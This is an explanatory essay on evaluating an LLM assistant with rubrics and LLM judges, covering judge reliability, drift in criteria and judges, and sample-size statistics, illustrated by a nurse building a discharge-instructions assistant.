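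To find out whether the wording or the judge is at fault, she could ask someone who has never heard her explain the criterion to apply the written rubric to the five texts. If that person also passes them, the problem is probably the wording, and if that person fails them, it is probably the judge. Someone from outside the ward would be best, because another nurse might fill the gap in the wording without noticing.

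It is sometimes harder to tell whether the rubric's wording or the judge is at fault. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges treated top marks with absolute wording, such as "Entirely accurate", differently from human raters. One judge seldom gave a top mark that people often gave. In five other cases, all five judges gave a top mark for coherence where people had chosen the level below. When several judges agree with one another but not with people, the wording is a plausible cause, but the judges may also share a fault. The paper did not test whether rewording would help.

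### Reversing a criterion

Another way to check a judge is to reverse a criterion and leave the text unchanged. A text that passes "makes no promise about the outcome" should fail "makes a promise about the outcome". Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with criteria written by clinicians.

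Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gemma-7b-it wrote the answers but did not judge them. Mistral-7B rewrote the criteria to reverse their meaning. The researchers checked the pairs of criteria by hand but do not report how many they rejected. The judge was evidently Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, which the paper names as the judge for its other experiments but not for this one.

The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma's answers and 32.2% with LLaMA's, while a coin toss would have reversed it half the time. The judge did worse than that because it answered "violated" to almost everything. With Gemma's answers, it found both versions of the criterion violated in 824 cases and both satisfied in 8. Its verdicts differed in the other 168 of the 1,000 pairs. About 170 would have differed if the two verdicts had been unrelated and each version had kept its number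 of passes. With LLaMA's answers, 322 of 999 pairs differed, compared with an expected 327.

The judge may have been right to fail some texts on both a criterion and its opposite. For example, the opposite of "tells the patient to take the tablet with food" could be "tells the patient to take it on an empty stomach", and a text that gives neither instruction should fail both. Only a strict negation guarantees that one version should pass. Bagaria and colleagues do not report how many of the reversed criteria were strict negations, so the judge's true error rate could be well below the 83.2% and 67.8% that they call inconsistent.

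They also ran a companion test without this problem, which kept the criterion the same and changed the answer. For each criterion, Mistral-7B wrote one answer to satisfy it and another to violate it. Across 493 pairs, the judge got both verdicts right in 37.7% and both wrong in 17.8%. Guessing would give 25% for each, so the judge responded only weakly to the difference between the answers. Mistral-7B may have written some answers badly, although the researchers inspected these by hand too.

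These results concern one small judge and one kind of material. Bagaria and colleagues write that model capacity is not the problem, but their evidence cannot support that claim because they tested no larger judge. Their findings matter most to builders who use a small model as a judge, as a hospital might if patients' notes could not leave its computers. The nurse could replace a few of her criteria with their strict negations and see whether the verdicts change.

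### What a checklist asks for

A month later, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) reported in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* that a rubric's content affected strictness far more than the choice of judge did. Their main task used security reports on 12 invented cloud systems. They had planted the security problems themselves, so they knew that 24 of the reports were correct and 48 were flawed. The rubrics were checklists of yes-or-no questions, and a report passed only if every answer was yes. The judges were three Anthropic models, Claude 5.5 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

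The researchers changed one thing at a time. The table shows the share of correct reports that passed a six-question checklist written by one of the researchers and a twelve-question checklist written by Opus.

| What varied | Researcher's checklist | Opus's checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (separate questions, Sonnet as judge) | 96% | 4% |
| Presentation: separate questions, one paragraph, or a score from 1 to 5 for each question | 96–98% | 4–8% |
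| Judge: Haiku, Sonnet or Opus | 96–100% | 0–4% |
| Number of questions | 96% with 2, 4 or 6 | 21% with 4, 2% with 8, 4% with 12 |

With Sonnet as judge, both full checklists caught every flawed report. But Opus often wrote questions that required things the task did not, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. A single question like this fails every correct report that lacks the recommendation. Even reasonable questions can make a checklist harsh, because their false failures add up, as they did in the tests of SPADE.

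The rule for combining the answers also mattered. In a separate test with another checklist written by Opus, allowing one "no" answer raised the share of correct reports that passed from 6% to 69%.

The choice of judge had a large effect when the rubric did not define the standard. On a general 1-to-5 scale where only a 5 passed, Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. Without a rubric, all three passed every correct report, but they also passed between 75% and 100% of the reports that had missed a security problem. The nurse should be wary of asking a judge for "a score out of five for quality", because much of the standard would come from the judge.

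The researchers found a similar effect in RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries that people had checked for unsupported claims. The judge passed 81% of the faithful responses with no checklist and 41% with a checklist of ten general questions. About half of the faithful answers failed a question that forbade conclusions beyond the source, although the human annotators had accepted such light inference. Presentation mattered more here, since the judge passed 75% of the faithful responses when the same ten questions were written as a single paragraph.

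The gap in the table shows how much a judge's strictness can change when its rubric doesn't fit the standard used to assign the grades. It doesn't show that people generally write better checklists than models, because the researcher who wrote the checklist had the unusual advantage of knowing which problems the researchers had planted.

All the judges also came from one family of models. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark for following instructions, found somewhat larger differences between judges from two companies. The judges answered the same yes-or-no questions about the same saved responses from 14 models. The average pass rate was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, 64.3% with OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This 6.9-point gap is small compared with the differences between the checklists in the security task, but it is larger than the 1.8 points between Claude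 Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 when the three judges' scores were averaged. A builder comparing two similar models therefore needs to use the same judge for both.

### When a model revises the rubric

If a checklist seems too strict or too vague, a builder may ask a model to improve it. Asgari and colleagues had models review their checklists for ambiguities and gaps over four rounds, without showing them any human grades. After Opus reviewed the researcher's checklists, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6% in one run and 11% in another. It fell to 6% after Haiku's review and to 64% after Sonnet's. The models kept adding requirements, mostly for advice on how to fix the problems.

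Review could also make a checklist too lenient. An earlier revision based on human labels had added a question asking whether a report mentioned every other real weakness. Opus deleted this question from nearly every checklist and once called it "vague". The share of unexpected omissions that the checklists caught then fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in another. Only 12 reports had such an omission, but the fall is too large for a few borderline verdicts to explain.

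To measure what each question contributed, the researchers used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. For these checklists, each failed report counts as one point, split equally among the questions that failed it. Three questions that fail the same bad report each get a third of a point of credit, while a question that alone fails a good report gets a full point of blame. During the reviews, models deleted 186 questions. Of these, 78 had each been the only question to catch some bad report, and just two had any blame.

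Tests written by the model did not reveal that the checklist was still failing 94% of correct reports. The judge's verdicts matched the model's intended ones on 71 or 72 of 72 test reports, evidently because the model had written the "good" reports to its own standard. A single revision based on 36 human labels raised the share of correct reports that passed from 6% to more than 80%. On the eight systems for which the model had seen no labels, 75% of correct reports passed. Each label was a pass or fail for a whole report, much like the nurse's thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

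Restricting the model to deleting or merging questions was safer, and did no harm on the security task. But on a set of human-labelled summaries, the share of good summaries that passed fell from 78% to 71%, though this difference could be due to chance. If the nurse asks a model to tidy her rubric, she should grade a few of the outputs whose verdicts change.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies would conflict only if their results applied to all judges. A rubric's content can determine how strict a judge is only if the judge responds to it, so Asgari and colleagues' results are good indirect evidence that the Claude judges applied their checklists. The Qwen judge in Bagaria and colleagues' study found most criteria violated whether or not they were reversed, so it might well have failed nearly every security report with either checklist.

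Neither team ran the other's test. The most direct comparison would be to give the Claude judges the reversed HealthBench criteria and the Qwen judge the security checklists. Until someone does this, Asgari and colleagues' advice to suspect the rubric first and the judge last is sensible for judges like theirs, but risky for a small model that nobody has tested on the task.

### When the judge changes

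A judge that applies a rubric well today may score differently after an update. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. They describe three kinds of judge drift: the judge may become stricter or more lenient overall, rank the outputs differently, or stop distinguishing between them.

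Qwen 3.6 differed from Qwen 3.5 mainly in being more lenient, by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones, so adding a fixed amount to every Gemma 4 score could not reproduce Gemma 3's results. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a specific explanation for each, so a sensible explanation is weak evidence that the score beside it is meaningful. Rewording the prompt partly restored the differences between scores, and the model could still tell good code from bad when reviewing it.

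A newer judge can be stricter or more lenient than the version it replaces. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 test proposals, but the newer Qwen and Mistral judges were more lenient than their predecessors. Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new judge on a saved set of outputs before relying on it, which takes about 200 model calls. If the scores have only shifted up or down overall, the builder can adjust for the shift. If the ranking has changed, the builder needs to rescore the old outputs or keep the old judge. If the new judge gives most outputs the same score, the builder should not use it.

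In everyday use, the assistant's outputs may change at the same time as the judge. Suppose the nurse's judge passed 90% of new texts in September but only 75% in October. The assistant may have got worse, or the judge may have become stricter. The nurse has saved 40 older texts with her own grades, and in September the judge passed 34 of them (85%). In October she runs the judge on the same 40 to check whether it has become stricter.

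| What changed | New texts that pass | Saved texts that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Only the judge | 90% → 75% | 85% → 70% |
| Only the assistant | 90% → 75% | 85% → 85% |
| Both | 90% → 75% | 85% → 80% |

The saved texts stay the same when the assistant changes, so apart from chance, only a change in the judge can move their pass rate. In the last row, the change in the judge accounts for about 5 of the 15 points, if it affects new and saved texts equally. The remaining 10 points could come from a worse assistant or from more difficult patients' notes. Her own grades on the saved texts would also show whether the judge's grades had moved closer to hers or further away.

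*Who Drifted* automates this comparison. Its monitoring system raises one alarm when scores on new outputs fall and another when the judge's scores on saved, human-labelled outputs change. If the alarm for saved outputs comes first, or soon enough after the other, the system attributes the drift to the judge. It does the same when both the judge and the assistant have changed, because scores from a changed judge are poor evidence about the assistant, so this result does not rule out a change in the assistant.

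In one test, a stricter scoring prompt lowered the average helpfulness score by 0.15 on a 0-to-1 scale. With the most time allowed for the second alarm, the system correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 simulated runs on one dataset and in all 120 on another. A change from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash was harder to detect because it moved most scores by less than 0.08. With 200 saved outputs and frequent rescoring, the system detected this change in all 60 runs on the first dataset and 50 of 60 on the second. With 50 saved outputs and less frequent rescoring, it detected the change in 7% of runs. With 40 texts, the nurse could therefore detect a large change in her judge but would probably miss a small one.

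Checking too often can also cause false alarms. On the first dataset, a common statistical test, repeated after every new score without correction, gave a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. If the nurse checked her pass rate every morning and investigated whenever it looked unusual, she would eventually investigate a change that was due to chance.

If the nurse's own criteria drift, the saved grades also go out of date, and she would have to regrade the texts before using them to check for further changes in the judge.

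### Would a stronger judge solve the problem?

One objection is that many of these failures come from weak or outdated models, so builders could simply use a better judge. This is partly right. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested whether seven judges followed a rubric when its numbers ran backwards, with 1 instead of 5 for the best outputs. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same assessment with either numbering. Judges don't always repeat their own scores even when nothing changes, so the researchers subtracted one rate of agreement from another:

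deficit = agreement when the same rubric is repeated − agreement when the scale is reversed

On SummEval, a set of news summaries, the older GPT-4o mini agreed with itself on 90% of scores when the rubric stayed the same but on only 65% when the scale was reversed. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 86% and 82%.

But a bigger or newer judge did not always do better. The larger of two Qwen3.5 models had a larger deficit than the smaller on four of the five datasets. GPT-5.4 still had a deficit of about 16 points on a dataset with a ten-point scale. Every judge had a deficit on at least some datasets. The nurse can avoid this fault by asking yes-or-no questions, which have no numerical scale to misread.

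Even a judge that follows its rubric well needs the right rubric. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, asked models to pick the better of two responses, using either the models' own rubrics or rubrics written by people. Their accuracy was 27 percentage points higher with the human rubrics. Models were good at checking explicit instructions but often missed requirements that a person would infer, such as the need for rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. The researchers had chosen difficult pairs, and in many of them the worse response looked more polished. The models dated from early 2026 or before.

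Later studies with stronger models have found similar results. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the reasons five judges gave for their grades, but no human grades, and had it clarify the parts of a rubric on which the judges disagreed most. On SummEval, agreement among the judges rose from about 0.58 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. Clarifying a rubric can therefore make judges more consistent with each other without making them agree more with people.

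Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, tested whether an assistant that satisfied a model's rubric would also satisfy an expert's. Claude Opus 5 and two other models each wrote rubrics for 105 HealthBench questions. GPT-5.6 Terra then edited its own answers to meet every item in a model's rubric, and the researchers counted how many previously unmet items in the expert rubric the edited answers met. Opus 5's rubrics led to a small but statistically significant improvement, while those of Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, led to none. However, when GPT-5.6 Terra edited its answers to fail the models' rubrics, they also failed many more of the expert items. A builder may therefore be able to use a model's rubric to detect that an assistant has become worse, even if the rubric is a poor guide to making it better.

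A strong model can still suggest many criteria that a builder would accept. It would probably suggest, unprompted, checking the doses in discharge instructions. But two nurses could write the same prompt and disagree about whether "a thin layer" is acceptable for a skin cream. A judge that receives only the prompt and the output cannot tell the nurses apart, so however capable it is, it will sometimes give a verdict that one of them would reject. Each nurse could tell the judge which rule she prefers, but a nurse who has not yet thought about creams would have to decide first.

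## How can a builder evaluate an assistant while the criteria are still changing?

A builder whose criteria keep changing cannot finish the rubric before testing the assistant, but she can alternate between the two if she records enough to see later what changed. Suppose the nurse starts again with her discharge assistant's prompt and no checks. She wants a test set, meaning a saved collection of graded outputs with checks she has some reason to trust.

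Much of the practical advice comes from Hamel Husain, a consultant, and Shreya Shankar, the first author of the EvalGen paper, so it is not independent of that study. Their online guide, *AI Evals*, grew out of questions from more than 5,000 engineers and product managers they had taught, and is not aimed at people like the nurse. They warn readers that the guide contains opinions about what usually works.

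### Reading before writing rules

The nurse needs realistic patient notes. *AI Evals* recommends real data wherever the builder is allowed to inspect it, then edited real data, and invented data only as a last resort, because invented medical cases often lack the subtlety of real ones. The nurse reads such notes every day, but she needs the hospital's permission before she sends them to an outside model. If she removes names and changes dates, she has to keep whatever made the notes difficult. For example, replacing two conflicting appointment dates with a single date would make the test easier.

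She picks 80 sets of notes at random from recent discharges and runs her prompt on the first 40. She reads each output beside its notes and writes down in plain words anything that would make it less useful, without giving scores or looking for causes. Then she groups similar remarks into kinds of failure. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals, and how is it performed?*, call these last two steps open coding and axial coding, terms from qualitative research. They advise people to read at least 30 outputs themselves before a model suggests failures, since its guesses could influence what they notice.

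The EvalGen study gives some support for reading outputs before choosing criteria. The two participants who did so found it very useful, though each had seen only two to four bad outputs before choosing. The figure of 30 comes only from Husain and Shankar's experience. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) calls writing a rubric before looking at any data a common mistake. The nurse could still start with the few rules she is sure of, such as keeping every dose, as the dietitians did with their sugar limits.

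She then reads the other 40 outputs in the same way. In this example, no output has more than one kind of failure.

| Kind of failure | First 40 outputs | All 80 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| A dose is missing or wrong | 5 | 9 |
| No advice on whom to ring about the wound | 4 | 8 |
| An unexplained abbreviation | 3 | 5 |
| A promise of a good outcome | 2 | 4 |
| One of two conflicting dates left out | 1 | 2 |
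| No bleeding warning for a patient on a blood thinner | 1 | 2 |
| Advice written to the patient when a carer gives the medicines | 1 | 1 |

### When has she read enough?

In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) advise builders to keep reviewing outputs until new ones stop revealing new kinds of failure or changing the existing kinds. They recommend reviewing at least 100 outputs, again based on experience. The nurse found no new kinds of failure in her second 40 outputs, but she can't tell from that alone how likely the next output is to reveal one.

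A formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea attributed to Alan Turing, gives an estimate:

chance that the next output shows a new kind of failure ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ outputs read

After 40 outputs, she had seen three kinds of failure exactly once, so the estimate was 3/40, or 7.5%. After 80, it is 1/80, or 1.25%. The formula works because any of the first 40 outputs could have been the last one she read, and only three of them would have shown her a new kind of failure, one that appeared in none of the other 39.

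The estimate depends on future outputs resembling those she has read. If she had picked the most awkward notes she could find, it would probably be too high for ordinary patients. It would also no longer apply if the ward began to treat different conditions or if she edited her prompt, so she leaves the prompt alone until she has finished counting.

The result also depends on how finely she groups failures. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that counting near-duplicates separately inflates the number of kinds seen once. If the five dose errors in the first 40 outputs involved five different medicines and she counted each as its own kind, the estimate would be 8/40, or 20%. If she put every failure under "unsafe or unclear", the estimate would be zero. A useful rule is to count a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures would not prevent it, which Li, Hays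 and colleagues mention as one option in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026).

Criteria drift can also make the nurse's counts wrong. Suppose that at output 60 she first objects to a text that lists medicines in a confusing order. If she doesn't go back, she will count this as a kind of problem seen once, although it may have been in six earlier outputs that she passed. She therefore has to recheck the earlier outputs whenever she adds a kind. Husain describes a tool that does this automatically while a person annotates.

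Even with careful counting, 1.25% is a rough figure. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), which applies the formula to a program that sorts data into clusters, warns that a stopping rule based on the estimate alone may stop too early, because the estimate varies a lot in small samples. A general guarantee, quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), shows how little is certain. With 95% confidence, the estimate from N outputs is within this distance of the true chance:

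1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(80)/N)

For 80 outputs, the distance is 58 percentage points. The nurse would have to read about 2,600 outputs to reduce it to 10 points. The guarantee has to hold for every possible pattern of failures, so the actual error is usually much smaller.

Her second batch gives a more useful limit. If the chance of a new kind had still been 7.2% after the first 40 outputs, she would have had only about a 5% chance of reading another 40 without finding one. Her results therefore fit any chance from zero to about 7%. But this calculation works only if she chose the size of the second batch in advance. If she had kept reading until 40 outputs in a row contained no new kind, she would have had many chances to get such a run by luck.

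Li and colleagues developed a limit on the chance that the next session will show a new kind of failure, and the limit stays valid however often a tester checks it. They tested it on records of AI coding sessions, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. On average, their method needed 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind was below 10%. The chance was only about 15% at the start, but it fell slowly because there were so many rare kinds. Letting a model do some of the labelling cut the human labels needed to 896 but raised the sessions needed to 8,943. The nurse's task is narrower and would probably need fewer outputs, but a firm guarantee may still require hundreds.

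The formula also doesn't account for how serious a failure is. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, a sample may miss a failure that is very rare and very harmful. The nurse can reasonably use her estimate to decide whether to read another batch before writing criteria, but it isn't enough evidence to tell the hospital that the assistant is safe.

### From kinds of failure to checks

*AI Evals* advises builders to fix gaps in the prompt first, then build automatic checks for failures that persist. The nurse never told the model to say whom to ring about the wound, to explain abbreviations or to avoid promises. She adds these three instructions and runs the new prompt on the same 80 sets of notes. The new prompt may cause new failures, so she reads the outputs again, this time grading each criterion separately.

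Next, the nurse chooses code or a judge for each criterion. The developers in the EvalGen study generally preferred code for formats, counts and particular phrases, and judges for vaguer qualities. She can use a ready-made text search to find the ward's phone number and a judge to look for promises. *AI Evals* recommends a separate judge for each kind of failure, and says the most common mistake is to ask one judge to catch too many.

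The guide also recommends pass-or-fail verdicts, as does the practitioner Eugene Yan in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators*. Yan points out that such verdicts let a builder measure directly what share of bad outputs the judge catches. He cites a test in which GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised more than 95% of summaries that agreed with their source but only 30% to 60% of those that did not. Its overall accuracy would have looked high if most summaries were good. The model is old, but the same problem can arise with any judge when bad outputs are uncommon.

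While grading, the nurse relaxes her dose rule to accept "a thin layer" of skin cream. This can only change the grades of outputs that failed the rule, so she rereads those few. If she tightened a rule, she would have to reread the outputs that passed it, which are usually many more. If she added a new rule, she would have to reread all 80. She can tell which outputs to reread only because she graded each criterion separately.

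Shankar and colleagues also suggest regrading after the criteria change. They expect this to make grades more accurate and consistent but did not test it. *AI Evals* similarly recommends that people who disagree about a grade add a definition or example that settles the case, relabel the affected outputs and record the reason for any decision that remains in dispute. The nurse can do the same when she disagrees with her own earlier grade.

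### What six bad outputs can show

The nurse has now fitted her checks to the outputs she graded, so she needs to test them on others. She runs the assistant on 40 new sets of notes and grades the outputs before looking at the checks' results, so that those results can't influence her. She grades six outputs as bad, and the checks fail four of those six, so their coverage is 4/6, or 0.67.

A Wilson interval shows how uncertain this is. It gives the range of true rates that fit an observed share p in a sample of n:

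(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With p = 4/6 and n = 6, the interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.90, so in the long run the checks might catch fewer than a third of bad outputs or nearly all of them. The 34 good outputs don't narrow the interval, because n counts only the bad ones.

| Bad outputs caught | Coverage | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
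| 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.30 to 0.90 |
| 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.00 |
| 20 of 30 | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.81 |
| 40 of 60 | 0.67 | 0.54 to 0.77 |

Any alignment score she calculates from these six outputs is just as uncertain. Larger tests have the same problem to a lesser degree. EvalGen's coverage of 0.33 in the offline medical test came from 27 bad outputs, which gives an interval of about 0.19 to 0.52.

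Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples for each kind of failure a judge must detect. The final test should include 30 to 50 failures if possible. If a failure occurs in one output in 20, the nurse would need to read about 600 random outputs to find 30 examples. She could find them faster by looking at outputs for patients whose cases are likely to trigger the failure, such as those who take several medicines. These examples would help her measure how often the judge catches the failure, but not how often the failure occurs in normal use. She might also miss failures among patients she had no reason to suspect.

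If she reads the two bad outputs that the checks missed and rewrites a judge's instructions to catch them, she can't use the same 40 outputs as a fresh test of the new judge. She can add them to her working set, but she needs new outputs for the next test.

### Versions, reference outputs and fresh outputs

One EvalGen participant asked about maintaining checks over time: "do I have to rerun this entire process?" The nurse can avoid rerunning everything if she can tell what has changed. Three simple records help with this, and she could keep them in a spreadsheet.

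| Record | How she uses it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Dated rubric versions | Saves a copy and a reason whenever she edits a rule | A deliberate change in her criteria |
| 30 reference outputs that never change | Regrades them at intervals without seeing her old grades | A change in her standard that she has not written down |
| The same reference outputs | Reruns the judge on them | Judge drift |
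| Fresh outputs | Grades a new random batch and compares the checks' verdicts | New kinds of failure, a change in the assistant or the notes, or checks that fit only old outputs |

*AI Evals* advises builders to update a test set as their product and its users change, and accepts that new scores may then not be comparable with old ones. That makes sense for a set meant to catch current failures. But the nurse needs outputs that stay the same to measure how her own criteria drift. She can keep a small, fixed reference set and let her main test set grow.

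Suppose she regrades the 30 reference outputs after two months and changes six grades. Her new rule explains two of the changes, which involve skin creams. If the other four are split evenly between changes from good to bad and from bad to good, she has probably been inconsistent. If all four went from bad to good, she may have become more lenient without noticing. But even if each direction were equally likely, all four would go the same way one time in eight, so she should reread the outputs before drawing a conclusion. The interval between gradings also matters, because a change as slow as the one among Chatbot Arena's voters would not show within one session.

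Regrading the 30 outputs doesn't show whether her new standard is better than the old one. She also still needs fresh outputs, because regrading can't reveal a fault that none of the 30 contains.

### A better rule or a lower bar?

A builder can raise an assistant's score just by loosening the rules, so to compare two prompts she has to grade both under the same version of the rubric. Suppose the nurse's original prompt passed on 49 of the 80 sets of notes under the first version of her rubric. Her new prompt passes on 62 under the second version, which accepts "a thin layer" of cream and allows common abbreviations such as "GP". When she regrades the original outputs under the second version, 57 of them pass. The rubric change therefore accounts for eight of the 13 extra passes, and the new prompt for five.

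The eight passes may still be justified, and the reason she recorded for each change can help her decide. If the reason is "Patients don't weigh cream at home," she could check it by asking some patients. "The model never gets this right" is a reason to change the model or the prompt, or to stop using the assistant for that task.

She can also apply the new rule to text from another source. If she would still correct a colleague's leaflet for using "GP", she has lowered the standard only for the assistant. The EvalGen participants who relaxed their proper-noun rule could have tried this by imagining that a paid assistant had made the list.

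The record of rubric versions may show a pattern that no single change reveals. Reading more outputs often turns up new faults, and adding criteria for them lowers the pass rate. If each of the nurse's last six changes raised the pass rate, she should review them, although each might have had a good reason. She should also stop editing the rubric before she tests the checks on fresh outputs, and save new ideas for the next version. These safeguards follow from the possible causes of drift, but the EvalGen study did not test them.

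*AI Evals* warns against aiming for a high pass rate. It says that a builder whose assistant passes every check probably isn't challenging it enough, and that a 70% pass rate may be more meaningful. This is reasonable advice for choosing difficult test cases, but a 70% pass rate on doses would be alarming. The guide also recommends keeping a check that always passes, even an expensive one, if the failure it guards against is serious enough.

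### What it costs one person

The nurse has read 200 outputs: 80 from the first prompt, 80 from the second and 40 fresh ones. If she took two minutes to compare each with the patient's notes, she spent nearly seven hours reading before writing any checks. Keeping the test set current takes more time. *AI Evals* suggests reading 10 to 20 outputs a week between larger reviews, which would take her 20 to 40 minutes. Regrading the 30 reference outputs takes another hour each time.

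The guide's minimum is much lower, at 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change. That allows at most 90 seconds for each, which may be enough to judge tone but not to check a long list of medicines. Husain and Shankar say that evaluation and studying errors took 60% to 80% of development time in their own projects. Someone who builds an assistant between shifts can't spend that long, and has no colleague to write code or grade a second set of outputs.

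If she has little time, it makes sense to spend it checking for failures that could harm a patient. She could check doses and bleeding warnings thoroughly and judge tone from an occasional sample.

For a small ward, it may take less work to read every text before a patient receives it. With five discharges a day, this would take about ten minutes. *AI Evals* suggests showing intermediate results to make such reading easier. In its example, a doctor checks extracted facts against links to a patient's records before a model writes the report. The nurse could have her assistant list each medicine and dose above the text, so that she can compare the list with the notes and then the text with the list. Her corrections would also give her new graded examples with little extra work.

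Automatic checks could still catch a mistake she misses at the end of a long shift. If the hospital wanted to send texts without anyone reading them first, it would need far stronger evidence than four failures caught out of six.
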